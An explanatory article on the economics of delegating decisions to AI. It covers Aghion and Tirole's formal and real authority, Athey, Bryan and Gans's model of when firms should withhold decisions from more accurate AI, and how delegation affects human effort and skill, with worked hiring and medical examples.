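# Do organisations hold back decisions from more capable AI, and what does delegation do to human effort and skill?

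## What does it mean to give a decision to an AI?

Giving a decision to an AI means that the organisation acts on the system's output without a person having to agree first. For example, a lender can let a model approve loans, and a hospital can let one set the order in which patients see a doctor. Economists who study organisations have a reason to doubt that an AI should make a decision just because it picks the right option more often than the staff do. Whoever holds a decision has the strongest reason to find out about it, so moving the decision changes how much people look, check and learn, and the organisation may still need them to do all of that.

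A retailer might have 300 applications for one store supervisor job, a hiring manager, and a screening AI that it owns, which reads and ranks the applications. In economics, the retailer is the principal, the party that owns the decision and assigns it. The manager is the agent, the human worker whose effort the principal wants. "Agent" here does not refer to "AI agents", and the software is called "the AI". The retailer can give either the manager or the AI decision authority, also called a decision right, which is the right to make the final choice.

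Effort is the work the manager puts into filling this particular vacancy, such as reading past the first page, ringing a former employer, or wondering why a strong candidate left two jobs in a year. The retailer can't observe effort directly. It sees only who is chosen, and a hire can turn out well or badly however carefully the manager chose. Skill is what the manager could still do without the AI. Practice builds it, and disuse may erode it. Judgement is the part of skill that lets the manager tell which candidate is better, including whether the AI's ranking is right.

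The manager also has his own tastes, and may prefer people who will be easy to supervise. If his favourite candidate is worth 80% as much to the retailer as the best candidate, economists say his alignment with the principal, written α, is 0.8.

This example raises several different worries, which people often treat as one. The manager may try less hard because the AI is good. Over the years, he may lose the ability to decide without it, or a new manager may never gain that ability. The retailer may keep the decision from the AI for one of those reasons. Proof that workers try less hard or lose skill would not show that any firm has withheld decisions from AI as a result.

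### Formal and real authority

The underlying theory is about people. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. Real authority depends on who has the information. A boss who knows little about the options does best to approve what a better-informed subordinate suggests, provided their aims are similar enough.

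Their model has a principal (she), an agent (he) and at least three projects that look identical at the start. Some projects would do serious harm, so neither would pick one at random. Both can search for information. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does with probability e. Each further point of probability takes more effort than the last. The principal's favourite project brings her B, and the agent's favourite brings him b. His favourite is worth αB to her, and hers is worth βb to him, where neither α nor β can exceed 1.

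Suppose she keeps authority. If she has learned the payoffs she takes her own favourite, whatever he proposes. If only he has learned them, she accepts his proposal. Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB, less the cost of her search.

The agent's search matters only when the principal's has failed, so an extra unit of probability that he learns the payoffs is worth (1 − E)b to him. If she hands over authority, he gets his favourite whenever he knows the payoffs, even if she knows them too. If only she knows them, he takes her suggestion and gets βb. The extra unit of probability is now worth (1 − βE)b to him, which is more whenever β is below 1 and she has some chance of finding out. With E at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the return to his searching rises from 0.4b to 0.7b. Since she has less say, she also searches less, which raises his return further. Aghion and Tirole call the result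 initiative.

In exchange, she gives up some control. With both efforts fixed, the two arrangements differ only when both parties know the payoffs, which happens with probability Ee. In that case, delegation gives her αB instead of B, so her expected loss is Ee(1 − α)B. This loss is small if their aims are close or if they seldom both know the payoffs.

A principal can therefore be worse off for knowing more. An overloaded boss investigates less and has to accept more of the projects her subordinates favour, but they work harder because their proposals are more likely to be adopted. Checking discourages effort when the job is to find out what the right choice is, as it largely is when picking a supervisor from 300 strangers. But when everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like, as with embezzlement or a false tax return, closer checking makes people behave better.

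A referee told Aghion and Tirole that delegation might make the agent lazier if he already knows of an option that he likes but that is bad for the principal. For example, a manager who can always hire his cousin has little need to read applications. This is a good objection. Aghion and Tirole replied that a sensible principal would rule out such an option beforehand or keep a veto, which is fair, though it assumes that she can recognise the option as a bad one. The agent in the basic model also does not respond to money, so authority is the principal's main way to influence his effort.

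A principal who is already very well informed, say from long experience of the business, should keep the decision, because the agent's initiative adds little. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans later put an AI into this framework and found reasons for a firm to withhold decisions even from a very accurate one.

### Authority in the laboratory

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned the model into a card game, which they ran mainly with students in Zurich. Each pair, a principal and an agent, saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Of the face-down cards, one paid the principal 40, another paid the agent 40, and the other 33 paid nothing. The principal first chose whether to keep the right to pick the card or give it to the agent. Both then chose an effort level between 0 and 100, which set their percentage chance of seeing all the cards.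 Higher effort cost more. The player without authority then recommended a card, and the player with authority picked one. Participants played ten rounds, with a new random partner each time.

The experimenters varied whether each player earned 20 or 35 points from the other's favourite card. In theory, a principal who wants only to maximise her expected earnings should never hand over authority if the agent's favourite card earns her 20 points, and should always do so if it earns her 35.

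| Agent's favourite pays principal | Principal's favourite pays agent | Principals handing over authority | Agents' average effort without authority | Agents' average effort with authority | Agents' choices at zero effort, without authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 16.3% | 22.8 | 68.1 | 39.0% |
| 20 | 20 | 13.9% | 14.3 | 68.3 | 49.4% |
| 35 | 35 | 35.5% | 26.5 | 58.7 | 28.5% |
| 35 | 20 | 42.7% | 17.3 | 65.1 | 50.3% |

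Principals mostly kept authority when that was the better choice, but they also kept it in about six rounds out of ten when delegating was better. In those cases, principals who did delegate earned 30% more in one version of the experiment and 45% more in the other. Pessimism about the agent doesn't explain this. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they expected the agent to work, and by those estimates delegating would have paid more in 68% of the rounds where they kept authority in the first version, and in 92% in the second. Inexperience doesn't explain much either. In a 50-round version with a larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time over the last 25 rounds.

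Principals seem to have disliked having the agent overrule them. Those who had delegated, found their best card and then seen the agent take a different one were markedly less willing to delegate in the next round. In another variant, the player without authority could not search, so a principal who delegated never learned what she had missed. Principals delegated 67.1% of the time in that variant, compared with 41.3% in a game where the agent could overrule them, even though delegation paid better in the latter.

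The effort figures matter more for AI. In nearly all sessions, agents stated their effort for both cases before learning who held authority, so the two columns compare the same people. Authority more than doubled their effort in every version. The theory predicted a rise of between 10 and 30 points, and the actual rise was between 32 and 54. Much of the gap came from agents who made no effort when they lacked authority, even though the first five points of effort cost only about six hundredths of a point. Others without authority worked harder than they had reason to, and the average effort without authority was fairly close to what agents' beliefs about the principal justified.

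This was a card game played for about $35, and no AI took part. It still supports the mechanism, because people who lacked the final say searched much less, and the drop was larger than their incentives alone would explain. It also makes firms' behaviour harder to interpret. The principals kept decisions at a financial cost to themselves, for reasons unrelated to motivating anyone, and a manager who won't let an AI decide may be doing the same.

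### Dividing the work with an AI

The retailer could also let the AI choose the supervisor and keep the manager as a fallback, the person who must choose when the AI fails or meets a case it cannot handle. He would step in if the system went down, for example, or if the retailer had never advertised the job before. Under this arrangement, he needs what he has learned about the applicants only when the AI does not deliver a choice. If it delivers one for 95 vacancies in 100, his preparation is useful for only the other five.

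Or the manager could decide, with the AI's ranking as advice. That gives him formal authority, but if he hasn't read the applications, he can do no better than approve the top name on the list, just as the uninformed principal approves her subordinate's proposal. In practice the AI then decides, so it has the real authority. A rule requiring a human signature can't prevent this by itself.

A third possibility is for the AI to settle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to the manager, who might get 40 doubtful applications out of the 300. Unlike a manager who serves only as a fallback, he has work every day, and he spends his time where it is most likely to matter. But the AI's confidence has to match its accuracy, because the manager never sees the mistakes it makes confidently. Of the applications on which it reports 95% confidence, it should be right on about 95%.

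These can blend into one another. Aghion and Tirole describe what they call contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can stop the project afterwards. She will stop it only if letting it run would do more damage than stopping it. With a hiring AI, offers would go out automatically and head office could withdraw one, but doing so would anger the candidate and might bring a legal threat. Head office would therefore presumably let many mediocre hires through before it withdrew an offer.

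### What "more capable" can mean

Suppose the vendor offers the retailer a more capable version of the AI. The new version might be more likely to identify the best option for the principal, or it might be more closely aligned with the principal's aims. An AI can improve in one of these ways without improving in the other. For example, an AI that learns from past managers' choices can get better at predicting whom those managers would have liked without getting better at finding good supervisors. The new version might also cover more cases, such as applications in other languages. Or it might be more reliable, meaning that it works as intended more often, whether or not its answers are better when it does.

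These differences affect the people who work with the AI. Two systems might each get about 80 of 100 vacancies right. One answers all 100 and makes 20 mistakes. The other is more cautious. It answers 84, makes 4 mistakes and hands back 16. The retailer needs a manager who can fill those 16 vacancies unaided if it uses the cautious system. If it uses the first system, it needs someone who can find 20 unflagged errors, which is harder to do and much easier to neglect.

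AI is already right more often than trained professionals in some demanding work. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, alongside a study in the journal *Science*. The system gathers information about the patient rather than starting from a prepared summary. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the AI coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts, decides what to ask about the patient's history, orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results come in.

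*Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. All the cases were simulations, the physicians worked alone rather than in specialist teams, and the study did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, in which patients will interact with the system while physicians assess them independently.

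The AI's 80% accuracy against the doctors' 47% seems to favour letting it name the diagnosis, but doctors might still catch some of the one in five emergency cases it missed. How many depends on which cases the doctors got right. If their successes were unrelated to the AI's, they would have had the answer in 47% of its misses, or about nine cases in every hundred. If they solved only cases that the AI also solved, they would add nothing. The two averages are compatible with either possibility. To correct any of those nine diagnoses, a doctor would have to work up the case independently and then judge correctly when to overrule a system that is usually right. A hospital that gives the AI the final say takes away much of the reason to do that work.

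## Why would a firm keep a decision from a better AI?

A firm can gain by leaving a decision with someone who is right less often than the AI. A person who has the final say searches harder for the best option, and what that person finds covers some of the cases the AI misses. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) worked out when this gain outweighs the loss from passing over the better decision-maker. They took Aghion and Tirole's model of authority and replaced the boss's own search with an AI. They also showed that a firm may turn down a better AI even if it is free.

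### The model

The options in the paper are abstract "projects", but they can also be the applicants for the retailer's supervisor job. As before, the manager's favourite is worth αB to the retailer and b to the manager, and the applicant who is best for the retailer is worth B to the retailer and βb to the manager. Leaving the job empty is worth zero to both.

As before, the manager has probability e of learning what the applicants are worth, at a cost g(e) that rises with e. The AI identifies the best applicant for the retailer with probability E, its success rate, and otherwise reports nothing. Using it has no cost per vacancy. In the basic model, it never recommends the wrong applicant, and everyone knows E.

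The retailer first gives authority to the manager or to the AI. The manager then chooses his effort, before he knows whether the AI has found anyone. Next, the side without authority reports to the other. The report can't be false, but it may leave things out. If the AI showed the manager what every applicant was worth, he would hire his favourite, so it names only the applicant who is best for the retailer. Finally, the side with authority picks someone or leaves the job empty.

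In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who gives up authority also searches less. An AI's success rate is the same whoever decides, so here only the manager's effort changes with who decides.

### Why authority raises effort

With the AI in the boss's place, the expected payoffs if the manager decides are

retailer: eαB + (1 − e)EB

manager: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

If the AI decides, what the manager knows counts only when the AI has found nobody:

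retailer: EB + (1 − E)eαB

manager: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

The manager adds effort until the last bit costs him as much as it brings in. Differentiating his payoff with respect to e gives his effort in each case:

manager decides: g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b

AI decides: g′(e) = (1 − E)b

As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager has more incentive to make an effort when he decides. The difference is E(1 − β)b, where E is the probability that the AI has found the retailer's best applicant and (1 − β)b is what the manager gains by hiring his own favourite instead. So all of his extra effort comes from the prospect of overruling the AI. If he would be just as happy with the retailer's choice (β = 1), having authority doesn't make him try harder.

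Both incentives shrink as E rises, so the AI reduces human effort whoever decides, though effort falls less steeply when the manager has authority. Athey and colleagues describe this as the danger that people will "fall asleep at the wheel". Dell'Acqua tested the idea on recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*.

### When the AI should decide

Write e_H for the manager's effort when he decides and e_AI for his effort when the AI does. The retailer's payoffs, in units of B, can then be rearranged:

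manager decides: E + (α − E)e_H

AI decides: E + α(1 − E)e_AI

Both begin with E, which is what the AI would deliver with no manager at all. The rest is what the manager adds. The AI should therefore decide if

α(1 − E)e_AI ≥ (α − E)e_H

If E is at least as large as α, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the AI should decide no matter how hard the manager would have worked. If E is smaller than α, the retailer faces a trade-off. When the AI decides, each unit of the manager's effort is worth more to the retailer, because the manager's knowledge is used only where the AI has failed, but the manager puts in less effort.

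To put numbers on this, let g(e) = e²/2. Then g′(e) = e, so effort simply equals the incentive, and the rule becomes

α(1 − E)² ≥ (α − E)(1 − Eβ)

The working paper has the ratio of the two efforts upside down in this special case and so gets 1 ≥ αβ, which is always true and would mean the AI makes every decision. The condition above follows from the paper's own effort equations.

Now suppose that α = 0.9, β = 0.5, b = 0.6 and E = 0.8. Without an AI the manager's effort would be 0.6, so he would succeed 60% of the time, against 80% for the AI. With the AI in place, 1,000 vacancies would on average turn out like this:

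| | Manager decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's effort | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Jobs going to the retailer's best applicant | 512 | 800 |
| Jobs going to the manager's favourite | 360 | 24 |
| Jobs left empty | 128 | 176 |
| Retailer's payoff per vacancy | 0.836B | 0.822B |

The retailer does better with the manager in charge, even though he is less capable than the AI, which has already cut his effort from 0.6 to 0.36. The retailer misses out on its best applicant 288 more times, but the manager's favourites are nearly as good and 48 fewer jobs stay empty.

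If the best applicant is worth $10,000 to the retailer, keeping the manager in charge brings in only $144 more per vacancy. The gain comes from his extra effort, which is worth $240. Had his effort stayed at 0.12, keeping him in charge would have lost the retailer $96, because he would sometimes have overruled a good suggestion.

The manager's authority is worth more when the AI is weaker. At E = 0.5, the retailer gets 0.68B if the manager decides and 0.635B if the AI does. The gap closes as the AI improves, and at E = 0.875 the retailer gets about 0.883B either way. Above that level of E, the AI should decide.

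With this cost function, the point at which authority should change hands is

E = (α(2 − β) − 1) / (α − β)

as long as α is greater than 1/(2 − β). If it isn't, the AI should decide whatever its success rate. The manager's stake b drops out. With β at 0.5, a manager whose alignment is 0.95 should keep the decision until the AI succeeds 94% of the time. At an alignment of 0.8 he should lose it at 67%, at 0.7 he should lose it at 25%, and at two thirds or below he should never have had it. So the argument depends heavily on a lopsided disagreement, in which the manager cares a good deal about getting his favourite and the retailer loses little by it.

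The choice also depends on how strongly effort responds to incentives. Suppose g(e) = e³/3 instead, so that a 1% larger incentive raises effort by about 0.5% rather than 1%. In the same example, the retailer should now let the AI decide, since it gets slightly more that way (0.862B) than with the manager in charge (0.860B). When a manager's effort hardly responds, the retailer gains little by giving up control. The working paper's remark about the cost curve is the opposite because of the inverted ratio.

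### Why a firm might want a worse AI

So far the retailer has had no choice over the AI's success rate. Suppose it could choose any rate up to the best that the vendor offers, at no charge. With a higher rate, the AI finds the best applicant more often, but the manager is less likely to know anything when the AI finds nobody.

Take g(e) = e²/2 again, set β and b to 1, and let the AI decide. The manager's effort is then 1 − E, and the retailer's payoff in units of B is

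E + α(1 − E)²

With α at 0.8 the payoff falls before it rises:

| AI's success rate | Manager's effort | Retailer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0.8B |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.6875B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7B |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.8B |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.908B |

With no AI, the manager always learns what the applicants are worth, and the retailer gets 0.8B. A free AI that succeeds half the time lowers this to 0.7B, because the manager now covers only half of the vacancies that the AI misses. The retailer would be better off without the AI until its success rate passes 0.75. But the AI that succeeds half the time raises the manager's own payoff, net of his effort, from 0.5 to 0.625.

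Putting him back in charge would not help here. Because β is 1, he would work no harder, and the retailer would lose control worth (1 − α)E(1 − E)B. The working paper mistakenly gives the derivative of this expression instead and infers that a weaker AI makes human authority more likely, but in this special case human authority is never better.

Athey and colleagues give two general conditions under which a firm always wants the better AI. One is that α is low enough, since a firm loses little when a badly aligned manager stops searching. The other is that effort does not respond too strongly, which they write as g′(e) / (g″(e)(1 − e)) ≤ 1 for effort under AI authority. With the quadratic cost function, a manager without an AI delivers a share αb of the retailer's best possible payoff. If that share is more than half, giving a weak AI authority does harm, because it disturbs an arrangement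 that was already working fairly well.

Even when the manager's and the retailer's interests are perfectly aligned (α = 1), the 50% AI lowers the retailer's payoff from B to 0.75B. They agree on whom to hire, but the manager still bears all the effort of looking. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds a related gap between the effort a firm wants and the effort a worker gives, but for a different reason. There the firm pays to run the AI and the worker doesn't, so the firm wants more human effort on each project than the worker chooses to give. In some cases the firm still wants effort after the worker has stopped giving any.

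Output can also fall in models where authority plays no part. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a worker uses an unreliable AI, and the loss of the worker's effort can outweigh what the AI contributes. Productivity can then keep falling as the AI becomes more proficient. In one version of the model, effort changes abruptly at the level of reliability where the worker's trust in the AI flips.

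Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a decision with no conflict of interest. A single person receives the AI's advice, decides how much more to find out, and then acts. The paper measures only the quality of the decision and leaves out what the person spent on information. In its medical example, treatment helps a low-risk patient a little and a severe case a lot, but it harms a patient with a contraindication. A doctor who would have ordered tests without the AI may find its advice decisive enough to skip them, and on average the decisions get worse. When advice can do harm in this way, it can be made steadily more informative in such a way that decision quality first falls and then recovers, much like the retailer's payoff in the table.

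Chen and colleagues also prove that this can't happen if there are only two possible states of the world. For example, advice can't worsen the decisions of a lender who cares only whether a loan will default. With more states, advice can change which questions people investigate as well as how much they investigate.

*Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about unused AI by studying how team members respond to each other's effort. Workers act one after another, and each sees whether the previous one made an effort, while the firm sees only whether the whole project succeeds. The firm can keep wages down by setting them so that anyone who sees a colleague shirk will shirk too, so that if one worker shirks, everyone after him does the same. An AI, however, works even if the person before it shirked. A worker who expects an AI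 to come next therefore has less to fear from shirking, and the firm must pay him more to keep him working.

The firm may therefore leave some of its AI capacity idle. In a team of three, it never replaces the middle worker, who passes on information about effort, and it replaces the first and last only some of the time, at random. It would even prefer an AI that can shirk, presumably because such an AI can maintain the threat. No one in this model chooses between projects, so the case for holding AI back doesn't rest on Aghion and Tirole's framework alone.

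### An AI that the manager dislikes

A firm that wants effort from its manager could also change what the AI recommends. Athey and colleagues suppose that an AI which has learned the payoffs recommends the retailer's best applicant only with probability μ. Otherwise it recommends an applicant worth less to both the retailer (ᾱB) and the manager (β̄b). They call 1 − μ the AI's bias.

If the AI decides, bias has no effect on effort. The manager's knowledge still matters only when the AI finds nobody, and his incentive is still (1 − E)b. If he decides, the AI's suggestion is what he is left with when he hasn't done his homework. Making it less attractive gives him a reason to do the homework:

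g′(e) = (1 − E(μβ + (1 − μ)β̄))b

For example, let α = 0.9, β = 0.8, b = 0.8 and E = 0.5, with the quadratic cost function. Without an AI, the manager's effort is 0.8 and the retailer gets 0.72B. With an unbiased AI, his effort falls to 0.48, and the retailer gets 0.692B if he decides or 0.68B if the AI decides. If the AI is instead biased, and always recommends an applicant worth 0.8B to the retailer but only 0.1b to the manager, his effort rises back to 0.76 and the retailer gets 0.78B, which is more than it gets with the unbiased AI or with no AI.

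With quadratic costs, the first small dose of bias pays if

(β − β̄)b(α − E) > (1 − (1 − Eβ)b)(1 − ᾱ)

The left-hand side reflects the value of the extra effort, and the right-hand side the loss from worse suggestions when the manager relies on them. (A footnote in the working paper gives this condition slightly differently, but this version is what the paper's payoffs imply.) Bias works best if it annoys the manager much more than it hurts the firm. In the earlier example, with the AI at 80%, bias is never worthwhile, because the left-hand side is at most 0.03 and the right-hand side is at least 0.064.

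### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues sort the possibilities by who decides and whether the firm wants the best AI it can get.

| Type | Who decides | AI the firm wants | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The AI | The best available | The AI is close to perfect and unbiased |
| Augmentation | The person | The best available | The AI is fairly weak, the person is well aligned, and effort responds little to the AI's quality |
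| Unreliable | The AI | One with a lower success rate than is feasible | The AI is strong and the person poorly aligned, but effort still matters and responds strongly |
| Antagonistic | The person | One whose suggestions the person dislikes | The AI is fairly weak, the person is well aligned, and effort responds strongly |

The retailer with the 80% AI is a case of augmentation. It keeps the manager in charge but would still benefit from a better AI, because its payoff rises with E throughout. Once the AI's success rate passes 87.5%, the retailer moves to replacement.

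Unreliable AI is the least well supported of the four types. It requires staff who are only moderately misaligned, because the paper's own proposition implies that a firm with badly aligned staff has little reason to protect their effort. The quadratic example doesn't quite produce this type either. The payoff there falls and then rises as the AI improves, so the retailer should use either the best AI available or none, never a deliberately weakened one. A weakened AI can be best if effort becomes extremely costly close to certainty. With g′(e) = −0.2 ln(1 − e), α = 0.95 and β = b = 1, a retailer that could have an AI with E = 0.5 does better to limit it to about 0.2. But its payoff is then 0.946B, barely more than the 0.944B it would get without any AI.

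Athey gives a natural example of antagonistic AI in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020). An AI trained on the decisions of hiring managers who prefer people like themselves learns to prefer the same people. The managers are content with its suggestions, so they have little reason to read applications. If the firm retrains the AI on a wider range of candidates, managers who still have the final say may start reading every application to make a case for the person they already wanted.

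This AI antagonises people because it is less biased, whereas in the formal model the firm adds bias, but the incentive works the same way. Using the numbers from the 80% example, if the AI copies the manager's taste, his effort is 0.12 even when he is in charge, and the retailer gets 0.742B. Retraining the AI to find the retailer's best applicant triples his effort and raises the payoff to 0.836B. But he puts some of that effort into defending the prejudice that the firm wanted to remove. Athey notes that letting the AI overrule him would solve this, but would leave the firm with an unmotivated manager.

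### What the theory predicts about firms

If firms behave as the model recommends, several things should be visible from outside:

- Some decisions stay with people after the AI has become more accurate than they are. This should happen mainly where staff want roughly what the firm wants and work much harder when they have the final say.
- Firms with the same AI divide authority differently. People whose aims differ most from the firm's lose their decisions first, even if they are good at their jobs.
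- As the AI improves, authority passes to it, at the latest when its success rate reaches the alignment of the person it replaces.
- Effort drops suddenly at the handover. In the 80% example, the manager's effort is still 0.34 just before the AI's success rate reaches 0.875 and only 0.075 just after, although the AI has barely changed.
- Some firms leave a free but mediocre AI unused, then adopt a much better one outright.
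- Firms that leave people in charge sometimes accept, or even choose, an AI whose suggestions those people dislike. Firms that let the AI decide have no such reason to do so.
- Training data differ with the AI's role. Athey and colleagues expect a firm to need repeated experiments to train an AI that will replace people, and to be more willing to use records of past human decisions for one that only advises.

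Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, also treat human checking as scarce and valuable, but they expect firms to deploy AI whose work nobody has verified, because the firm collects the gains and others bear part of the risk. In Athey and colleagues' model, the firm bears the whole loss when neither the AI nor the manager finds a good option. If it could pass some of that loss on to customers or the public, it would value the manager's attention less and hand over the decision sooner.

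## When does that argument fail?

In the example with the 80% AI, the retailer gained $144 per vacancy by leaving the manager in charge. That margin is small and depends on assumptions that many firms won't meet. Relaxing them one at a time mostly weakens the case for the manager and sometimes reverses it, though one realistic change makes it much stronger.

### A very good AI, or a weak manager

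The case for letting the manager decide fails once the AI's success rate E reaches his alignment α. Beyond that point, the AI's suggestions are worth more to the retailer on average (EB) than the manager's favourite (αB), so the retailer would rather he hadn't read the applications at all.

This ceiling is less strict than it looks. A firm can raise α through recruitment, training, career paths and rules on what staff may choose. The basic model also assumes that the AI never recommends the wrong person, so E is not the accuracy figure a vendor would quote. If the AI makes mistakes, α has to be compared with the average value the AI delivers per vacancy. Suppose it names someone for 95 vacancies in 100, is right about 90% of them, and a wrong hire costs the retailer half of what the right one would have brought in. The AI then delivers only about 0.81B per vacancy, and a manager with an alignment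 of 0.9 is no longer ruled out.

The claim that a firm may prefer a worse AI is more fragile because it depends on the manager doing well unaided. When the AI decides and effort costs are quadratic, the retailer's payoff in units of B is E + αb(1 − E)², which never falls as E rises if αb is at most one half. In the earlier example, where α was 0.8 and b was 1, a free AI that succeeded half the time lowered the payoff from 0.8B to 0.7B. If b is 0.5 instead, so that the manager alone succeeds half the time, the same AI raises the payoff from 0.4B to 0.6B, and one that succeeds 90% of the time raises it to 0.904B.

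Whatever the cost function, the retailer can get at least EB by letting the AI decide, so it never gains by refusing outright to use an AI that does better alone than the manager does alone. On the emergency cases in Microsoft's study, physicians scored 47% and the AI scored 80%, which rules out refusing the AI in those cases.

The manager doesn't need to be good to keep the decision, because b has no effect on where authority should change hands when costs are quadratic. But b does affect the gain from his authority. In the 80% example, halving b halves that gain to $72.

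### When both fail on the same cases

The model also assumes that the manager is as likely to succeed on vacancies where the AI has failed as on any others. That is doubtful if the same thin or misleading applications cause both to fail. The table shows the 80% example recalculated for a manager who does worse or better than his average on the vacancies the AI gets wrong.

| Manager's success rate where the AI fails, relative to his average | Payoff if manager decides | Payoff if AI decides |
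|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.770B | 0.800B |
| Half | 0.800B | 0.805B |
| The same | 0.836B | 0.822B |
| Double | 0.926B | 0.886B |

The result reverses when his success rate on the AI's misses is below 62.5% of his average. His knowledge then mostly duplicates the AI's, and he uses it to replace the retailer's best applicant with his own favourite.

An AI trained on managers' past decisions may well share their blind spots. But a person can know things that the AI can't. Athey and colleagues mention a driver who can cope with an unusual street layout around construction work, and a hiring manager who notices what isn't on a CV. A second copy of the AI is unlikely to know these things either. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that copies of one system, within a firm or across firms, may make correlated mistakes that don't cancel out. It also cites a fact-checking experiment by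 Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which full delegation to the AI beat combinations of people and AI, so adding a person doesn't always improve the result.

A person's knowledge can justify letting them decide, even if their effort never changes. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies a principal who sees an algorithm's prediction and then either acts or leaves the choice to someone with private information. Xu's motivating case is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where reports of maltreatment with high enough risk scores go forward automatically and a social worker decides on the rest.

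Suppose the agency wants to investigate whenever the chance of maltreatment is above 30%, the social worker investigates only above 50%, and the algorithm puts a report at 35%. If the social worker's own information would move that figure to either 20% or 60%, the two would agree either way, so the agency should delegate. If it would move the figure only to 25% or 45%, the social worker would never investigate, so the agency should act itself. Xu also finds that the most informative algorithm may not be the best one to build, and that always requiring a human to decide can make decisions worse.

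### When the AI's answer comes first

In the model, the manager decides how hard to work before he knows whether the AI has found anyone. The result depends on this assumption more than on any other. The assumption fits a driver in a partly self-driving truck, who has to be watching the road before the AI fails. It fits hiring less well, because a manager can often wait for the AI's ranking before deciding how hard to work.

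Suppose he waits until the AI reports whether it has found anyone. In the 80% example, he then works at 0.6 on the vacancies where it has found nobody, whoever decides. If the AI decides, he does no work on the others, and the retailer gets 0.908B. If he decides, he also works at 0.3 on the vacancies where the AI has found someone, only to find someone he likes better, and the retailer gets 0.884B. The AI should therefore decide at every success rate. A better AI also always helps, because it no longer makes him less prepared for its failures.

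Silent failures have the opposite effect. Suppose the AI always names someone, and in the 20% of vacancies where it is wrong, the person it names is worth no more than an empty job. If the AI decides, nobody knows when to call on the manager, so he does nothing and the retailer gets 0.8B. If the manager decides, the retailer gets 0.836B. His authority is worth $360 per vacancy instead of $144, and he should keep it until E reaches α. So the argument fits an AI whose mistakes go unnoticed much better than one that returns the cases it can't settle.

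Even then, a person who has the right to decide may accept the AI's answer without thinking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who sees the AI's recommendation and can accept it or solve the problem alone. The person accepts unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than a certain margin. That margin is the cost of the effort divided by the sum of the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one. If a correct answer earns $10, a wrong one costs $10 and thinking costs $2, the margin is 10 percentage points. Someone who would be right 85% of the time then accepts the answers of an AI that is right 76% of the time. The manager had a reason to make extra effort because he wanted to hire his own favourite, and a person who only wants to be right lacks that reason.

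The treatment example from Chen and colleagues shows how much worse decisions can get when advice stops people from looking further. In it, 30% of patients are low-risk, 60% have a contraindication and 10% are severe. Treatment is worth 1, −3 and 3 respectively, and withholding it is worth 0. Without an AI, the doctor's tests cost 0.244 per patient and lead to decisions worth 0.364. If an AI identifies exactly the severe cases, the doctor treats those patients and does no further testing on the rest, because it is no longer worth its cost. The doctor's net payoff rises from 0.120 to 0.300, but the decisions are worth 17.6% less because the low-risk patients who would have benefited go untreated.

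Advice can also make people examine a case more closely. Another example has three high-stakes categories, worth 30 each if the person classifies the case correctly, and a routine category worth 5. In four cases out of five, the AI's advice makes the routine category more likely, and on the paper's figures the effort people put into gathering information falls from 0.40 to about 0.09. In the remaining fifth of cases, the advice makes the routine category less likely, and effort rises to about 0.74. People look less when the advice makes the remaining questions seem unimportant, and more when it suggests they face a high-stakes distinction. The quality of decisions still falls in this example, but by only 0.6%.

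Chen and colleagues also prove a general test. Advice is safe if, whatever a person believes at first, they would decide at least as well, on average, from the beliefs the advice might leave them with as from their initial belief. With the standard entropy-based cost of information, problems of sorting cases into categories pass this test if every category carries the same stakes, or if there are only three categories. Making advice easier to understand does not fix the problems that fail the test, because clear advice can persuade people to stop investigating when they might have ignored advice that was hard to read and kept going.

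### What the manager costs

Athey and colleagues assume that the manager will take the job in any case, so his wage plays no part in their argument. In the 80% example, he adds $360 per vacancy to what the AI delivers alone if he is in charge, but only $216 if he is the fallback. If employing him for this work costs more than $360 per vacancy, the retailer should use the AI alone and no longer has to choose who decides.

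The argument can also fail because a firm often pays for the manager's time, whereas the model treats his effort as a private burden. He works three times as hard when he is in charge, and if this takes three extra hours at $48 an hour, the extra pay uses up the whole $144. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, likewise shows that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

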